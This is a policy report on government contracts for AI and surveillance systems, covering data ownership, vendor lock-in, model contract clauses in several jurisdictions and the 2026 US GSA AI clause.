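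Rogelberg (2026) reported in *LAPD was one of Flock Safety's biggest government customers* that when the police left, they also lost access to the plate data Flock had stored and would regain it only under a new contract. This gave Flock some leverage in the talks. In a statement published by Los Angeles Council District 14, city councilmember Ysabel Jurado asked what would happen to the data already collected.

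One of the Flock agreements named the police as sole owner of the data, but it may have expired. It covered the 50 cameras lent after the Palisades fire and required Flock to store the data for five years without charge. According to the LAPD Office of the Inspector General, the agreement had a six-month term from January 2025, yet the cameras were still on loan in July 2026. Unless the two sides had extended it, the ownership clause had expired a year earlier.

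The lapse may also have affected plate images from Axon, because officers had relied on Flock's application to search them. The police still owned those images, but unless Axon offered its own search tool, they had no practical way to find a particular car in them.

The police department probably found it easier to suspend Flock's service because it had spent little of its own budget on the 138 cameras. Flock had lent 50 of them for free, a council district had paid for 39, and the Los Angeles Police Foundation had bought the other 49 with donations from homeowners' associations.

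Within days the police were negotiating a new agreement. They wanted to own all data and metadata from the cameras and to bar Flock from sharing the data or training AI with it, Rogelberg reported. The police commission ruled that any new contract for plate readers, with Flock or anyone else, would need public input and a vote, according to Los Angeles Council District 13's *What the Flock is going on with Mass Surveillance in LA?* (2026).

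### The Axon template

On 22 September the commission voted 3–0 for a ten-year, $235 million contract with Axon. It covers more than 1,600 patrol-car cameras with plate readers, as well as body cameras, Tasers, cloud storage and Draft One, software that writes police reports. Officials said the contract would be the template for all plate-reader vendors, according to MyNewsLA's *LA Council to Consider Review of Police Camera Contracts* (2026).

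Officials said at the time that they had tightened the department's retention and sharing policies, but public accounts of the vote do not describe the template's data clauses. The best guide to those clauses is probably the terms that the police demanded from Flock in July, and the old Axon contract is another. According to the inspector general, the Axon contract was clear about ownership, security, deletion and the buyer's ability to take its data elsewhere, but it lacked specific terms on retention, searching and sharing with other police forces. A template that only strengthened ownership would therefore repeat what the old contract already did well.

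In October, Police Chief Jim McDonnell issued a department-wide notice on data ownership, privacy and safeguards. The department can discipline officers who violate such a notice, but the notice does not bind Axon unless the contract contains the same rules.

The City Council reviewed a smaller agreement that the commission had approved the same day, a free three-month trial of 30 Axon cameras on streetlights. Councilman Hugo Soto-Martinez wanted an independent audit of past use of plate data first, along with stricter limits on access and sharing. A committee backed a veto 3–2 on 20 October, according to MyNewsLA's *Council Committee Recommends Against Proposed ALPR Streetlight Pilot Program* (2026).

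A week later the full council voted 9–6 to send the trial back to the commission, but the motion needed ten votes and failed. The trial will go ahead, according to MyNewsLA's *Divided Council Approves License Plate-Reader Pilot Program for LA* (2026). Councilman John Lee, who supported the trial, asked the commission to audit the results before any expansion and to identify everyone with direct or indirect access to the data. The ten-year contract went to the council separately, according to *LAPD ALPR Pilot Approved as Axon Tech Deal Heads to City Council* (2026).

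### The NHS decision in 2027

NHS England's initial commitment to Palantir ends in 2027, partway through a contract that could last seven years. The agency can leave then without proving that Palantir did anything wrong, but moving the work elsewhere would take much longer than giving notice.

The data would probably be the easiest part to move, since the NHS controls its format and structure. The products hospitals use every day, such as tools for managing waiting lists, would be harder to move because any part that depends on Foundry would need rewriting.

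Hospitals would then have to recreate the rules on which staff can see which records, repeat their privacy assessments and retrain users. For safety, the NHS would want to run both systems side by side until their figures matched, paying two suppliers in the meantime. If it waited until 2027 to choose a replacement, it would still need Palantir during the changeover.

In June 2023, before announcing who would supply its new data platform, NHS England gave Palantir a transition contract worth about £25 million to move existing services there from its pandemic data platform. The contract is only a rough guide to the cost of switching platforms. It also paid for running the existing services, so the sum overstates the cost of that move. But the new platform was also Palantir's, and moving to a rival's software would need much more rewriting.

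### Sources of lock-in

| Source of lock-in | Example | Would owning the data remove it? | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data format | New York's analysis, which Cobalt could not read | No | A duty to export in a named open format, with documentation |
| Derived work | Detectives' links; NHS products built on Foundry | Partly, if the clause covers analysis and custom software | Ownership of both, and code that runs without the vendor's platform |
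| Hardware | Flock's cameras in Evanston | No | A deadline for removal, or equipment that works with other software |
| Fees | Evanston's $145,500 | No | Termination for convenience, or a shorter contract |
| Retraining | Hospital staff who use the NHS platform | No | Time and money for a gradual changeover |

Ownership terms would help most with work derived from an agency's data. If New York's contract had made the links between records police property, Palantir would have had less room to refuse to hand them over. The police would still have needed another clause on format, because they could have owned the files without being able to read them.

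Ownership terms would also help stop vendors from using a customer's data after the customer has left, though this problem is not strictly lock-in. Syracuse could have prevented it by refusing the perpetual licence. Stating that the city owns its data would not have been enough, because Flock's contracts include both that statement and the licence.

Buying several products from one vendor makes these obstacles worse. The City of Berkeley's police oversight board acknowledged the operational benefits of a single supplier but warned that it makes it harder for a city to negotiate privacy terms and arrange independent audits. In San José, Mayor Matt Mahan asked whether a combined Axon contract for Tasers and body cameras would create "platform dependence". Officials replied that the savings outweighed the risk. According to Local News Matters (2025), they expected to save $6.6 million over five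 years, but they measured this against alternative estimates from Axon.

Baltimore's police asked the city to approve a ten-year, $153 million contract with Axon without competitive bidding, warning that changing providers would be extremely complicated and costly. They said a change could also put at risk the technology they needed to comply with a federal consent decree, a court-supervised agreement to reform the department. The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, reported that the contract nearly tripled the annual cost, largely because of AI features. Officials who want to avoid competitive bidding have a reason to exaggerate the cost of switching, but a department that uses one company's cameras, storage and report-writing software would have a lot to replace. Los Angeles is about to acquire a similar bundle.

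### The EU's rules on changing cloud provider

The European Union's Data Act, which began to apply on 12 September 2025, tries to remove some of these obstacles. It covers cloud services, including software rented over the internet, and gives public bodies the same rights to switch providers as other customers.

A cloud contract must let the customer start a switch with no more than two months' notice. The provider then has 30 days to help move the data while keeping the service running. If meeting that deadline is technically impossible, the provider must explain why within 14 working days and can take up to seven months. The customer can extend the period once. After the move, the customer has at least 30 more days to retrieve its data, and the provider must then erase it.

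Until 12 January 2027, a provider may charge a customer no more for switching than the switch costs the provider. After that date, it may not charge for switching at all. Customers of software services must be able to export their data in a commonly used, machine-readable format, unless the EU has set a more specific standard.

The Act's definition of exportable data would have strengthened the New York police's case because it covers the data a customer enters, the data generated by its use of the service, and the accompanying metadata. Providers can withhold their own trade secrets, but the contract must list the excluded categories, and the exclusions may not impede or delay the switch. Palantir could still have argued that the structure of the links was secret, but it would have had to list that exclusion in the contract and show that it did not hinder the switch.

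The Act does less about the other obstacles. It does not make a vendor take down cameras or pay to retrain staff. According to its recitals, the explanatory text before the legal rules, early-termination penalties are not switching charges, so a European city in Evanston's position could still face a bill for the unused years. The ban on switching charges and the export-format rules do not apply if most of a service's main features were custom-built for one customer. A welfare model written for a single city might therefore be exempt. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to relax the rules further for customized services under older contracts.

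It is less clear whether the duty to erase covers anonymized data. The duty applies to data that the customer generated or that relates directly to the customer, and a vendor could argue that data no longer fits that description once it removes identifying details.

American cities get no help from the Act, and neither does NHS England, because the United Kingdom has left the EU. They have to negotiate such terms themselves.

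### Cities that left Flock

The evidence from plate readers does not support a strong claim of lock-in. By March 2026 at least 42 American jurisdictions had ended, paused or declined contracts with Flock, according to the Berkeley oversight board's letter to the city (Berkeley PAB, 2026). Smalley's list of customers Flock has lost includes Seattle, Cambridge and Dayton, as well as Austin and Eugene, whose contracts are described above. Eugene's contract had a clause that let the city leave for any reason it considered in the public interest, which Evanston's contract apparently lacked.

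Flock told Illinois Times in 2025 that it operated in more than 5,000 communities. The 42 are equal to less than 1% of that number, and some of the 42 had never signed a contract. The count also excludes cities that wanted to leave but decided the fees were too high.

Plate readers are also among the easier systems to give up. Most Flock customers kept images for 30 days, so a city that left lost at most a month of them. Los Angeles, whose data Flock stored for five years, lost access to much more. Other companies sell similar cameras, and officers need little training to use them. Some cities have chosen to do without plate readers altogether, but a state cannot stop deciding who qualifies for Medicaid while it looks for a new supplier.

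## Model contract clauses

Several governments have published model clauses, standard wording that public buyers can copy into their contracts instead of drafting their own exit terms and audit rights. Most are voluntary, and they often leave the buyer to add the terms an investigator would need.

### The EU clauses

The European Commission supports a network of public buyers that published its first AI clauses in September 2023, building on terms that Amsterdam had written in 2018. The European Commission (2023) suggested that buyers could also use them for simpler, rule-based software. An update followed on 5 March 2025. Its full set, *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (European Commission, 2025), is for systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, including many used in policing and welfare. The Commission calls it a working document that does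 not reflect its official position.

The clauses give the buyer all rights in the data sets it supplies and those created under the contract, including versions the supplier has cleaned, labelled or enriched. The supplier may use them only to perform the contract. It must destroy them when the buyer asks and, if the buyer demands it, provide "feasible evidence of the destruction". It must hand them over in a common file format the buyer chooses. A licence like the one Eugene gave Flock would conflict with these terms.

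However, the parties can make exceptions in Annex B, a form they fill in themselves. They can add purposes for which the supplier may use the buyer's data, or exempt data from destruction. A perpetual licence could therefore enter the contract through the annex without any change to the main text.

The definition of data sets covers data "used in the development of the AI System", which clearly includes training data. It may not include the finished system's outputs, such as fraud scores or plate readings, unless the supplier later uses them to improve the system. A buyer could remove this doubt by listing generated data in Annex B.

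The supplier must keep the logs it controls until the contract ends and then hand them over. Real-time access is optional, but a buyer without it could still ask for logs under the audit clause, which covers all information needed to show that the supplier complies. The buyer may audit the supplier once a year and after any substantial modification. It may hire an independent auditor, interview the supplier's staff, visit its premises and publish the conclusions. The buyer pays the auditor, and it also pays the supplier a reasonable fee unless the audit finds a breach.

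For decisions about individuals, another optional clause requires the supplier to help the buyer explain how the system produced a result. This help can include disclosing the source code, data sets and model parameters. The buyer may share this information with the person affected as far as necessary. Houston's teachers had no such right and could not check their own scores.

The clauses do not settle who owns the model, and they set no deadline for reporting an incident. A supplier that finds its system in breach must correct it immediately and inform the buyer, but a sharing error that broke none of the clauses would not trigger this duty.

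A lighter version of the clauses covers systems that are not high-risk. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Model Contractual Clauses for procurement of non-high-risk AI systems*, this version encourages suppliers to provide technical documentation, logging and record-keeping. Even this may be too much for some purchases, and the Oregon State Bar's *A Resource Map EU Model Clauses for AI Procurement* gives the example of a tool that drafts marketing text for staff to check.

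Albert Sanchez-Graells, a scholar of public procurement law, writes in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* that the 2025 update was "really minor" and that the new commentary does little to explain how the clauses fit into the rest of a contract. This matters because the rest of the contract will cover ownership of the model and most limits on liability.

### Australia, Canada and American cities

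Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) published its AI clauses on 17 March 2025. They cover sellers that use AI to provide a service and sellers that build an AI system for the buyer, according to the Australian Government Solicitor's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) model clauses* (2025). The clauses are not mandatory, but in *New model clauses for AI*, Dawson, Clarke and colleagues (2025) expected other customers to adopt at least some of them. The law firm Mallesons warned in *The DTA's Model AI Clauses* that a buyer who insists on approving each use of AI takes on extra work and delay.

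The Digital Transformation Agency's *AI Contract Template (Cloud version)* is a complete contract for AI that runs on the seller's or another company's servers. It includes termination for convenience, incident notification, logging, data portability and the return of the buyer's data. Audits of the seller's AI records, access to source code and document retention are marked optional, although they are among the terms an investigator would most want.

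The template also states that if a vendor later makes staff click "I agree" to other terms, those terms "will not be enforceable". Flock's American customers had no such protection when they signed order forms that referred to terms on its website.

Canada instead regulates the buyer through its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal departments that use software to make or support decisions about people. A department that uses proprietary software must obtain and safeguard every released version. The government must also keep the right to examine and test the system for an audit, investigation or court case, and to let outside experts do so. The vendor keeps its ownership, and the government must protect the software from unauthorized disclosure. Because the department keeps old versions, an auditor can test the one that made a disputed decision, which would have been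 difficult in Rotterdam after several years of retraining.

In the United States, the GovAI Coalition publishes an addendum that local governments can attach to a vendor's contract. The coalition's *A Guide to Our Deliverables* (2024) describes ten provisions, on subjects such as accuracy, bias, human oversight, incidents and audits. Data privacy was "outside the scope", so the coalition pointed to a separate example. A city that attached only the addendum could therefore gain an audit right but still be bound by the vendor's terms on data use.

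In July 2026 Everett signed a two-year, $460,000 contract with Govstream, an AI software company. The contract's AI terms follow the coalition's list so closely that the city probably adapted the template. The City of Everett's *AI Supplemental Terms* override any conflicting terms, and breaking them is a material breach. The company must switch off an AI feature when the city asks, and it has 30 days to fix any feature that the city finds breaks the requirements.

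The City of Everett's *Govstream Service Agreement* (2026) requires the company to let the city measure error rates, to cooperate with audits at no extra cost, and to keep records for at least seven years after the final payment. The agreement does not specify which records.

State governments have their own model clauses. Under the California Department of Technology's *State Model Generative AI (GenAI) Special Provisions* (2025), the state keeps ownership of any data it adds to a vendor's training data. Another copy of these provisions, the California Department of General Services' *GenAI Special Provisions*, gives the state reasonable access to security logs at no cost. These logs may show who broke into a system, but not necessarily how the system produced a particular answer.

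### Berkeley's nine amendments

The Berkeley Police Accountability Board did not start from a template. It went through Flock's proposed agreement and asked the city council to require nine changes before approving it:

1. Limit Flock's general licence to providing the service, and end it with the contract.
2. Delete or narrow the perpetual licence over anonymized data.
3. Require the city's written consent before Flock turns on, changes or expands features that affect access, sharing or searches.
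4. Raise the liability cap for data breaches and unauthorized access.
5. Require the city's consent before Flock transfers the agreement.
6. Let the city leave without proving a breach.
7. Let the city leave if Flock breaks the law, faces an indictment or is implicated in unauthorized sharing.
8. Make Flock delete all the city's data at the end, including anonymized data, and certify this in writing.
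9. Set minimum financial penalties for unauthorized access, features or sharing, outside the liability cap.

The eighth amendment would be hard to carry out without the second, because Flock may be unable to identify one city's share of the anonymized data. Not granting the licence at all would be simpler.

None of the nine amendments requires Flock to keep search logs. The board separately recommended that police audit the logs at least monthly, but they can only do so if the logs are kept. Even with all nine amendments in force, Berkeley could still have had the same problem as Mountain View, which was missing search records from 2024.

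There appears to be no public account of which amendments, if any, Berkeley obtained. A city ordinance requires enforceable sanctions for intentional violations, and the board's one legal argument for the ninth amendment was that the cap on Flock's liability was so low that it made this requirement meaningless.

| Function | EU high-risk clauses | Australian cloud template | GovAI addendum | Berkeley's proposed amendments | Canada's directive |
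|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title to data | Buyer's, for data it supplies or the contract creates | Parties fill in a table of rights | Left to other terms | No change; already the city's | Not covered |
| Vendor licence | Only to perform the contract, unless Annex B adds more | Depends on that table | Left to other terms | Ends with the contract | Not covered |
| Use for training | Only to perform the contract, unless Annex B adds more | Clauses on training data and data mining | Left to other terms | No general product development | Not covered |
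| Access to model and logs | Yearly audit; real-time logs and source code optional | Logging; audit of AI records and source code optional | Audit right | Not covered | Right to test every released version |
| Incident notice | Notice of corrections, without a deadline | Notice of incidents | Provision on incident response | Not covered | Not covered |
| Preservation of evidence | Supplier keeps logs until the contract ends | Document retention optional | Seven years in Everett's version | Not covered | Department keeps every released version |
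| Return of data | In a common format the buyer chooses | Return and portability clauses | Left to other terms | Not covered | Not covered |
| Certified deletion | Evidence if the buyer demands it | Clause on destruction | Left to other terms | Written certificate, including anonymized data | Not covered |

### Owning the system or buying access

These texts differ on what a public buyer should pay for. Some people argue that it should own both the data and the model. Others would have it leave the model, and perhaps some of the data, with the vendor and buy strong access rights.

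Ownership helps an agency most when its relationship with the vendor breaks down. An access right depends on the vendor's cooperation and often ends with the contract, while an agency with its own copy can still use it after the vendor has gone bankrupt or stopped responding. An owner can also hire another company to repair the model or use its own staff, as Amsterdam did when it retrained its model. Kim and Kesari (2026) add in *How State Governments Should Purchase AI* that a vendor's rights over training data, the model's design or performance figures can make a system hard to audit or replace. State AI contracts in EPIC's data last seven years on average, so a buyer may be bound by a bad term for a long time.

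Vendors have three good arguments for access instead of ownership. The first is price. If a vendor spends $5 million building a model and sells it to 100 cities, each city needs to contribute $50,000 towards that cost. If one city demanded exclusive title, the vendor would lose the other 99 customers and have to charge that city the full $5 million. A city could ask for a copy and leave the title with the vendor, but the vendor could still lose sales if the copy reached a competitor.

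The second argument is security. Every extra copy of a model or its source code could be stolen, and a small town may protect its copy badly. People who learned which variables a fraud model uses could also adjust their claims to avoid detection. The third argument is that a supervised inspection puts trade secrets at less risk than handing over files does.

These arguments apply mainly to the model. They are much weaker for audit logs, settings and generated data, which describe the agency's own work and reveal little about how the vendor built its product. For example, a vendor can hand over a list of everyone who searched a city's cameras without giving a competitor anything useful. The price argument is also weaker for this information, although storing and exporting records for each customer costs something.

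The case for owning the model depends on whether the agency will ever need to run or change it without the vendor. A welfare office has a better reason than a police force to pay for ownership, because a custom eligibility system is harder to replace than plate readers. The welfare office would also need programmers who understand the code, as the states that own their Medicaid systems have found.

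Escrow is a compromise between the two. An independent third party holds a copy of the source code and releases it to the buyer if an agreed event occurs, such as the vendor's bankruptcy. The Australian template has an optional escrow clause. Escrow keeps the vendor's code secret unless such an event occurs, but the buyer may then receive code that it cannot run without the vendor's servers, or a version that is several years old.

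Buyers also need to know what vendors will accept. The Open Contracting Partnership warns that unrealistic demands for transparency or accuracy can prolong negotiations or make them fail. Compliance Week's *GSA's draft AI clause turns governance into a contractual mandate* criticized the US federal clause drafted in 2026 for departing sharply from commercial practice.

### Three failures run through the clauses

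The clauses look different when applied to actual failures, because some of the strongest-sounding ones would not have helped.

Mountain View already owned its data, so a title clause would have added no protection against a sharing setting that nobody announced. The EU clauses require a supplier to provide new documentation after a "substantial modification", but such a setting would qualify only if it affected compliance with the clauses or changed the system's intended purpose. Berkeley's third amendment fits much better because it requires written consent before Flock activates a sharing feature. However, if the setting was already on when Flock installed the cameras, Flock could argue that it had not activated anything. The clause should therefore also require sharing to be off by default and every change of settings to be logged.

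Somebody would still have to check compliance with these clauses. The GovAI Coalition's *AI Governance Handbook* (2025) lists licence plate readers among the systems that always need a review, and a vendor's update can trigger a new one. That new review depends on the vendor reporting the update or an employee noticing it. One person could compare the list of approved agencies with the search log every month, as the Berkeley board wanted. The department would also need a technician who understood the settings.

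Berkeley's ninth amendment would set penalties higher than the cost of compliance. The proposed agreement would have capped what Flock owed at one year's fees. A guide in the National Law Review treats a higher cap for data breaches as a middle ground, which a vendor might accept more readily than unlimited liability. If the contract set a fixed sum for each unauthorized activation, the city would not have to prove how much harm a search had caused.

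Austin needed a lasting total of license plate scans but had to delete the plate data after seven days, and nobody could verify the total. Owning the data or having its deletion certified would not have preserved it. The EU duty to keep logs for the whole contract comes closer, but it focuses on events that may reveal a risk or lead to a substantial modification, and a routine scan does neither. Everett's seven-year rule might cover a total if the vendor had recorded one.

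The missing term would require the vendor to send the city a weekly count of scans per camera, without plates. An employee could check in a few minutes that the figures had arrived and looked plausible. As a penalty, the city could deduct a small amount from the next bill for each missing week. The Australian template's service credits, which reduce the price when a seller misses an agreed standard, would suit this purpose. This penalty would not have helped under Austin's original arrangement, because the police had to collect the records themselves and sometimes forgot.

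New York's police wanted the links their detectives had made in Palantir, but no other software could read the export. The EU clauses would have let the police choose the format and would have covered enriched versions of their data. However, Palantir could have argued that the links were not data sets "used in the development" of its system, so the contract would have needed to name them. Palantir's other objection concerned its intellectual property. GovEx, a centre at Johns Hopkins University that advises governments on data, addresses this in its model terms, *Data Ownership and Usage Terms for Government Contracts*. Under these terms, the vendor guarantees that its intellectual property will not restrict the agency's use of the software to create and maintain government data.

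The Open Contracting Partnership (2026) also recommends open interfaces, full data access and help with the transition. A buyer should test these terms before it needs them. Once a year, a technician could load a sample export into another program and check whether the links survive. To encourage the vendor to cooperate, the buyer could withhold part of the final payment until the full export loads correctly, but this gives the vendor little incentive if the buyer has paid several years in advance.

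### Laws that apply whatever the contract says

A legislature can spare each city this negotiation. A 2025 Virginia law on licence plate readers gives police ownership of both the plate data and the audit logs. Police must delete most plate data after 21 days but keep the logs for two years. The provision on logs is unusual, because Eugene's ownership clause does not mention them. Washington's Driver Privacy Act similarly requires agencies to obtain their logs, and also regulates what vendors may change.

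California's 2025 law on police reports written with AI, SB 524, requires police to keep the first draft for as long as they keep the official report. They must also keep an audit trail that identifies who used the software and which recordings it drew on. Vendors may not sell or share what the police put into the software, or use it for their own purposes. But they can still access the data to fix faults, reduce bias and improve accuracy, which may allow some of the product improvement that cities have tried to prevent by contract.

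Contracts cannot override laws like these, but someone still has to enforce them. California had banned sharing plate data with agencies outside the state years before federal agencies searched data from Mountain View's camera. The ban gave the city a reason to act once it knew about the searches, but nobody had checked for them. Each law also covers only one technology, so Virginia's plate reader law does not apply when a welfare office there buys a fraud score.

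The EU's AI Act is much broader, but in July 2026 the EU postponed its main duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from December 2027 to systems such as welfare scoring and from August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Until then, a buyer who wants a supplier to keep logs, document the system or manage its risks will mostly have to put those duties in the contract. The model clauses are therefore more useful now than their drafters probably expected. They will remain useful afterwards, because the Act's duty to keep logs depends on who controls the logs, which a contract can settle.

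### Whether anyone uses the clauses

The best evidence on what contracts contain comes from Kim and Kesari, who classified 3,771 provisions in 215 AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah. Boilerplate made up 77% of the provisions, while 5.3% concerned transparency, including audit rights and reporting duties, and 2.4% concerned fairness and accountability. The roughly 200 transparency provisions average fewer than one per contract, and probably some contracts had several and many had none. The figures do not show how many contracts followed a model text, or whether anyone had used an audit right.

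The GovAI Coalition grew from about 150 agencies in March 2024 to around 900 by June 2026, but membership is weak evidence of what an agency's contracts contain. Slides by the GovAI Coalition (2025) mention more than 100 shared purchasing contracts and agencies that have written policies from its templates, but not how many vendors have signed the addendum. None of the member cities that Johnson and colleagues interviewed used the coalition's templates unchanged.

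A few governments show signs of using model clauses. Everett's Govstream contract is the clearest example, and the DC government's *AI Procurement Handbook* includes standard AI provisions. The City of San José requires vendors to meet its AI requirements if its digital privacy officer requests it, so vendors may avoid them if the officer makes no request.

There seems to be no published count of signed contracts that use the EU or Australian clauses. No study appears to have compared agencies that adopted model clauses with similar agencies that did not. The clauses are also recent. A state that signed a contract of average length, seven years, in 2023 will not have to renew it until 2030, unless it reopens the terms or leaves early.

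## The 2026 US federal clause and the industry's objections

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other US federal agencies can order from, so its standard terms apply to far more purchases than one city's amendments do. It proposed an AI clause in March 2026, rewrote it in June after vendors objected, and issued it that autumn. The three versions show which data rights the GSA asked for, dropped and kept.

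### The rules before the clause

US purchasing rules usually give the government a licence to what a contractor writes rather than ownership of it, and the licence's breadth depends mostly on who paid for the work. Civilian agencies normally get "unlimited rights" in data and software first produced under a contract, so they may copy, change and publish the material and let others do the same. A contractor may usually withhold what it developed at its own expense, or supply it with "limited rights" (for data) or "restricted rights" (for software), which largely confine it to the government's own use. Defence rules add a middle category for work that both sides funded. For the first five years or so, the Pentagon may share such material with other contractors only for government purposes.

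For commercial software, by contrast, the government normally accepts the vendor's standard licence if it is consistent with federal law and meets the agency's needs. The government did not pay to develop the product, and vendors would be slower to sell to it if they had to rewrite their terms. GSA's main catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts, the Multiple Award Schedule, typically includes these licences, according to *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley. If an agency ordered a chatbot from the catalogue, its rights over prompts and logs therefore depended largely on the vendor's wording.

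The White House budget office (OMB) memo M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), requires agencies' AI contracts to state who owns what. The contracts must permanently bar vendors from training publicly or commercially available AI on an agency's non-public inputs and outputs unless the agency explicitly consents. They must also address vendor lock-in, for example by providing for the transfer of data and models to a new supplier or for rights to code written under the contract. Vendors must give agencies the access and time to test a system on data the vendor has not seen.

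The memo covers solicitations issued from the end of September 2025 and exempts national security systems. It encourages standard terms but supplies none, so each agency had to draft its own.

### The draft of 6 March

GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the first draft of clause GSAR 552.239-7001, gave the government "full ownership" of government data and custom developments. Government data covered whatever an agency put into the system and whatever came out, including logs, metadata and anonymized data. Custom developments included configurations and fine-tuned models made for the agency. The vendor kept its base model and got a revocable licence to use the government's data during the contract. It could not use the data to guide its own business decisions or to train models, except perhaps for the agency itself.

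These terms were much stronger than Flock's terms in Eugene, especially on logs and anonymized data. The draft also required exports in open formats that preserved the relationships between records, so that another system could rebuild them. New York's police needed such a term when they tried to move their detectives' links out of Palantir.

The clause overrode any conflicting vendor terms. Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors*, an early legal reading, described such conflicts as likely. However, the parties to an individual order could agree to revise the paragraphs on ownership, privacy, portability and changes to the model. A vendor in a strong bargaining position could have used this to regain the rights the clause denied it, much as a supplier could use Annex B of the EU clauses.

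The draft also let the government use the system for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing a request because of the vendor's own policies. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) points out that GSA released the draft soon after the Pentagon's public dispute with Anthropic over limits on use.

GSA at first allowed two weeks for comments. After requests from industry, it extended the deadline to 3 April and left the clause out of that spring's update to the catalogue.

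### The revision of 17 June

GSA published the second draft in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, at 91 FR 36559. In the notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), the agency said it wanted feedback before deciding how to proceed.

The largest change narrowed the clause to cases where a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chatbots, processed government data. The clause exempted LLMs built into common commercial products, such as word processors, and LLM uses that were "incidental" to the main purchase. Crowell & Moring points out in *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) that the draft did not define "incidental".

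GSA also protected material that vendors owned before the contract. The March wording gave the government ownership of all content the system generated. If a legal publisher sold a chatbot that quoted the publisher's own commentary, that could have included the quoted passages. The June draft calls such earlier material "Background Data" and lets vendors keep ownership of it in its original form.

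The vendor no longer had to disclose source code, model weights (the model's learned parameters) or trade secrets. The government's licence to use the system now covered only the work described in the contract, rather than any lawful purpose. A duty to "maximize" the use of American models replaced the outright ban on foreign AI.

GSA also narrowed vendors' liability. Under the March draft, a vendor would have had to pay the reasonable costs of taking a system out of service if the agency ended the contract because the model violated the government's "unbiased AI principles". Those principles came from a 2025 executive order against ideological bias in AI. In June GSA added a written warning, a chance to fix the problem, and a cap on the costs set as a percentage of the contract's value.

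The government kept its ownership of data and custom developments (PolicyRisk, *GSA Seeks Input on AI Data Protection Regulations*, 2026). Vendors still had to report incidents within 72 hours, keep the relevant logs for at least 90 days, and, at the end of the contract, permanently delete government data and certify the deletion.

### The second round of objections

The main industry comments came from sellers' associations, so they are more reliable evidence of what vendors disliked than of what the clause would cost. In August the contractors' association PSC (2026) welcomed the narrower licence and the protection of contractors' intellectual property. It still wanted GSA to narrow the ownership terms and phase the clause in, and it warned about the compliance burden.

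The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement objected in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that the clause departed from commercial practice, put contractors' existing intellectual property at risk and left unclear when an LLM had "processed" data. The last objection seems fair, because a document may pass through several tools, only one of which contains an LLM. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare similarly warned in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (2026) that the exceptions do not define their limits.

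Many contractors build their products on another company's model, and the clause required them to pass its duties on to that company. BSA, a trade association for software companies, objected that contractors cannot "flow up" requirements to LLM developers. A small firm that rents a model from a large laboratory on standard terms has no more power to change those terms than the cities Johnson and colleagues interviewed. For the government, though, a promise from the contractor alone means little if the data is stored on the developer's servers.

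Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were also among the critics, whose main complaints included the possible exclusion of open-source AI (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule.

### The clause as issued

GSA issued the clause at the end of September as a class deviation, a standing departure from its published regulations that it can make before formal rulemaking. According to Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026), GSA had received more than 75 comments over the summer. The clause took effect on 19 October, and contracting officers may add it to existing contracts. GSA planned to put it into the Multiple Award Schedule on 6 November, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

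The vendor's duties now pass only to subcontractors that handle government data. This change partly addresses BSA's objection and follows Nvidia's argument that "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". The prime contractor remains responsible for implementing the clause.

| Term | Draft of 6 March | Draft of 17 June | Clause as issued, in Will's account |
|---|---|---|---|
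| Systems covered | All AI except common commercial products | LLMs that process government data, with exemptions | Only when the government buys AI; includes AI-enabled document and productivity tools |
| Data and custom developments | Government owns both | Government owns both | Not mentioned |
| Source code, weights and trade secrets | No express protection | Vendor need not disclose them | Not mentioned |
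| Decommissioning costs | No cap | Percentage cap, after a warning | Cap of 25% of the affected order |
| Government may suspend use | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | At any time |
| Deletion | Certified in writing | Permanent and certified | Not mentioned |

The three terms marked "Not mentioned" probably carried over, because Will lists the changes since June. The suspension row shows that GSA did not retreat on every point.

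A newly defined term, "government usage context," may matter for logs. It means records that exist because the government used the LLM and that reveal how it works or support a material inference about its non-public activities. For example, the number of questions an immigration office asks each night might reveal a planned operation, even if nobody can see the questions. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, had proposed a similar test.

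However, the clause excludes "technical system-level" information from the government's data. A vendor might classify its record of which model version answered a question as system-level information. The record contains no information about the agency, but an investigator would need it to find out whether an update had caused an error.

Outside groups gave the resulting clause a cautious welcome. In Will (2026), *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, calls it a significant improvement and a stronger foundation for protecting government data. EFF's legal director, Corynne McSherry, worries that officials could use the right to test for "unsolicited ideological content" to reject models whose answers they dislike. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry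 group, says some parts could still deter technology companies from selling to the government.

### Plate readers, fraud scores and sepsis alerts

The March draft would probably have covered a licence plate reader, a fraud score or a sepsis alert if an agency had bought it through GSA, because all three use trained models and none is a common commercial product like a word processor. The draft might also have applied to some local police, because it counted anyone entitled to buy through GSA as "the Government", and federal law lets state and local governments order technology from GSA's catalogue.

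The June change removed Flock's plate readers, Rotterdam's fraud model and Epic's sepsis model from the clause's scope, because none of them is an LLM. The clause might apply if a vendor added an LLM that let officers search footage by typing a description, provided the LLM was a material feature. Even then, if the issued clause keeps the June definition that Alston & Bird describes, it would protect only the data submitted to the LLM and the content the LLM generated.

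The narrower scope probably also excludes FEMA's damage model, because that model assessed aerial images. FEMA lacked the rights to share the model's output.

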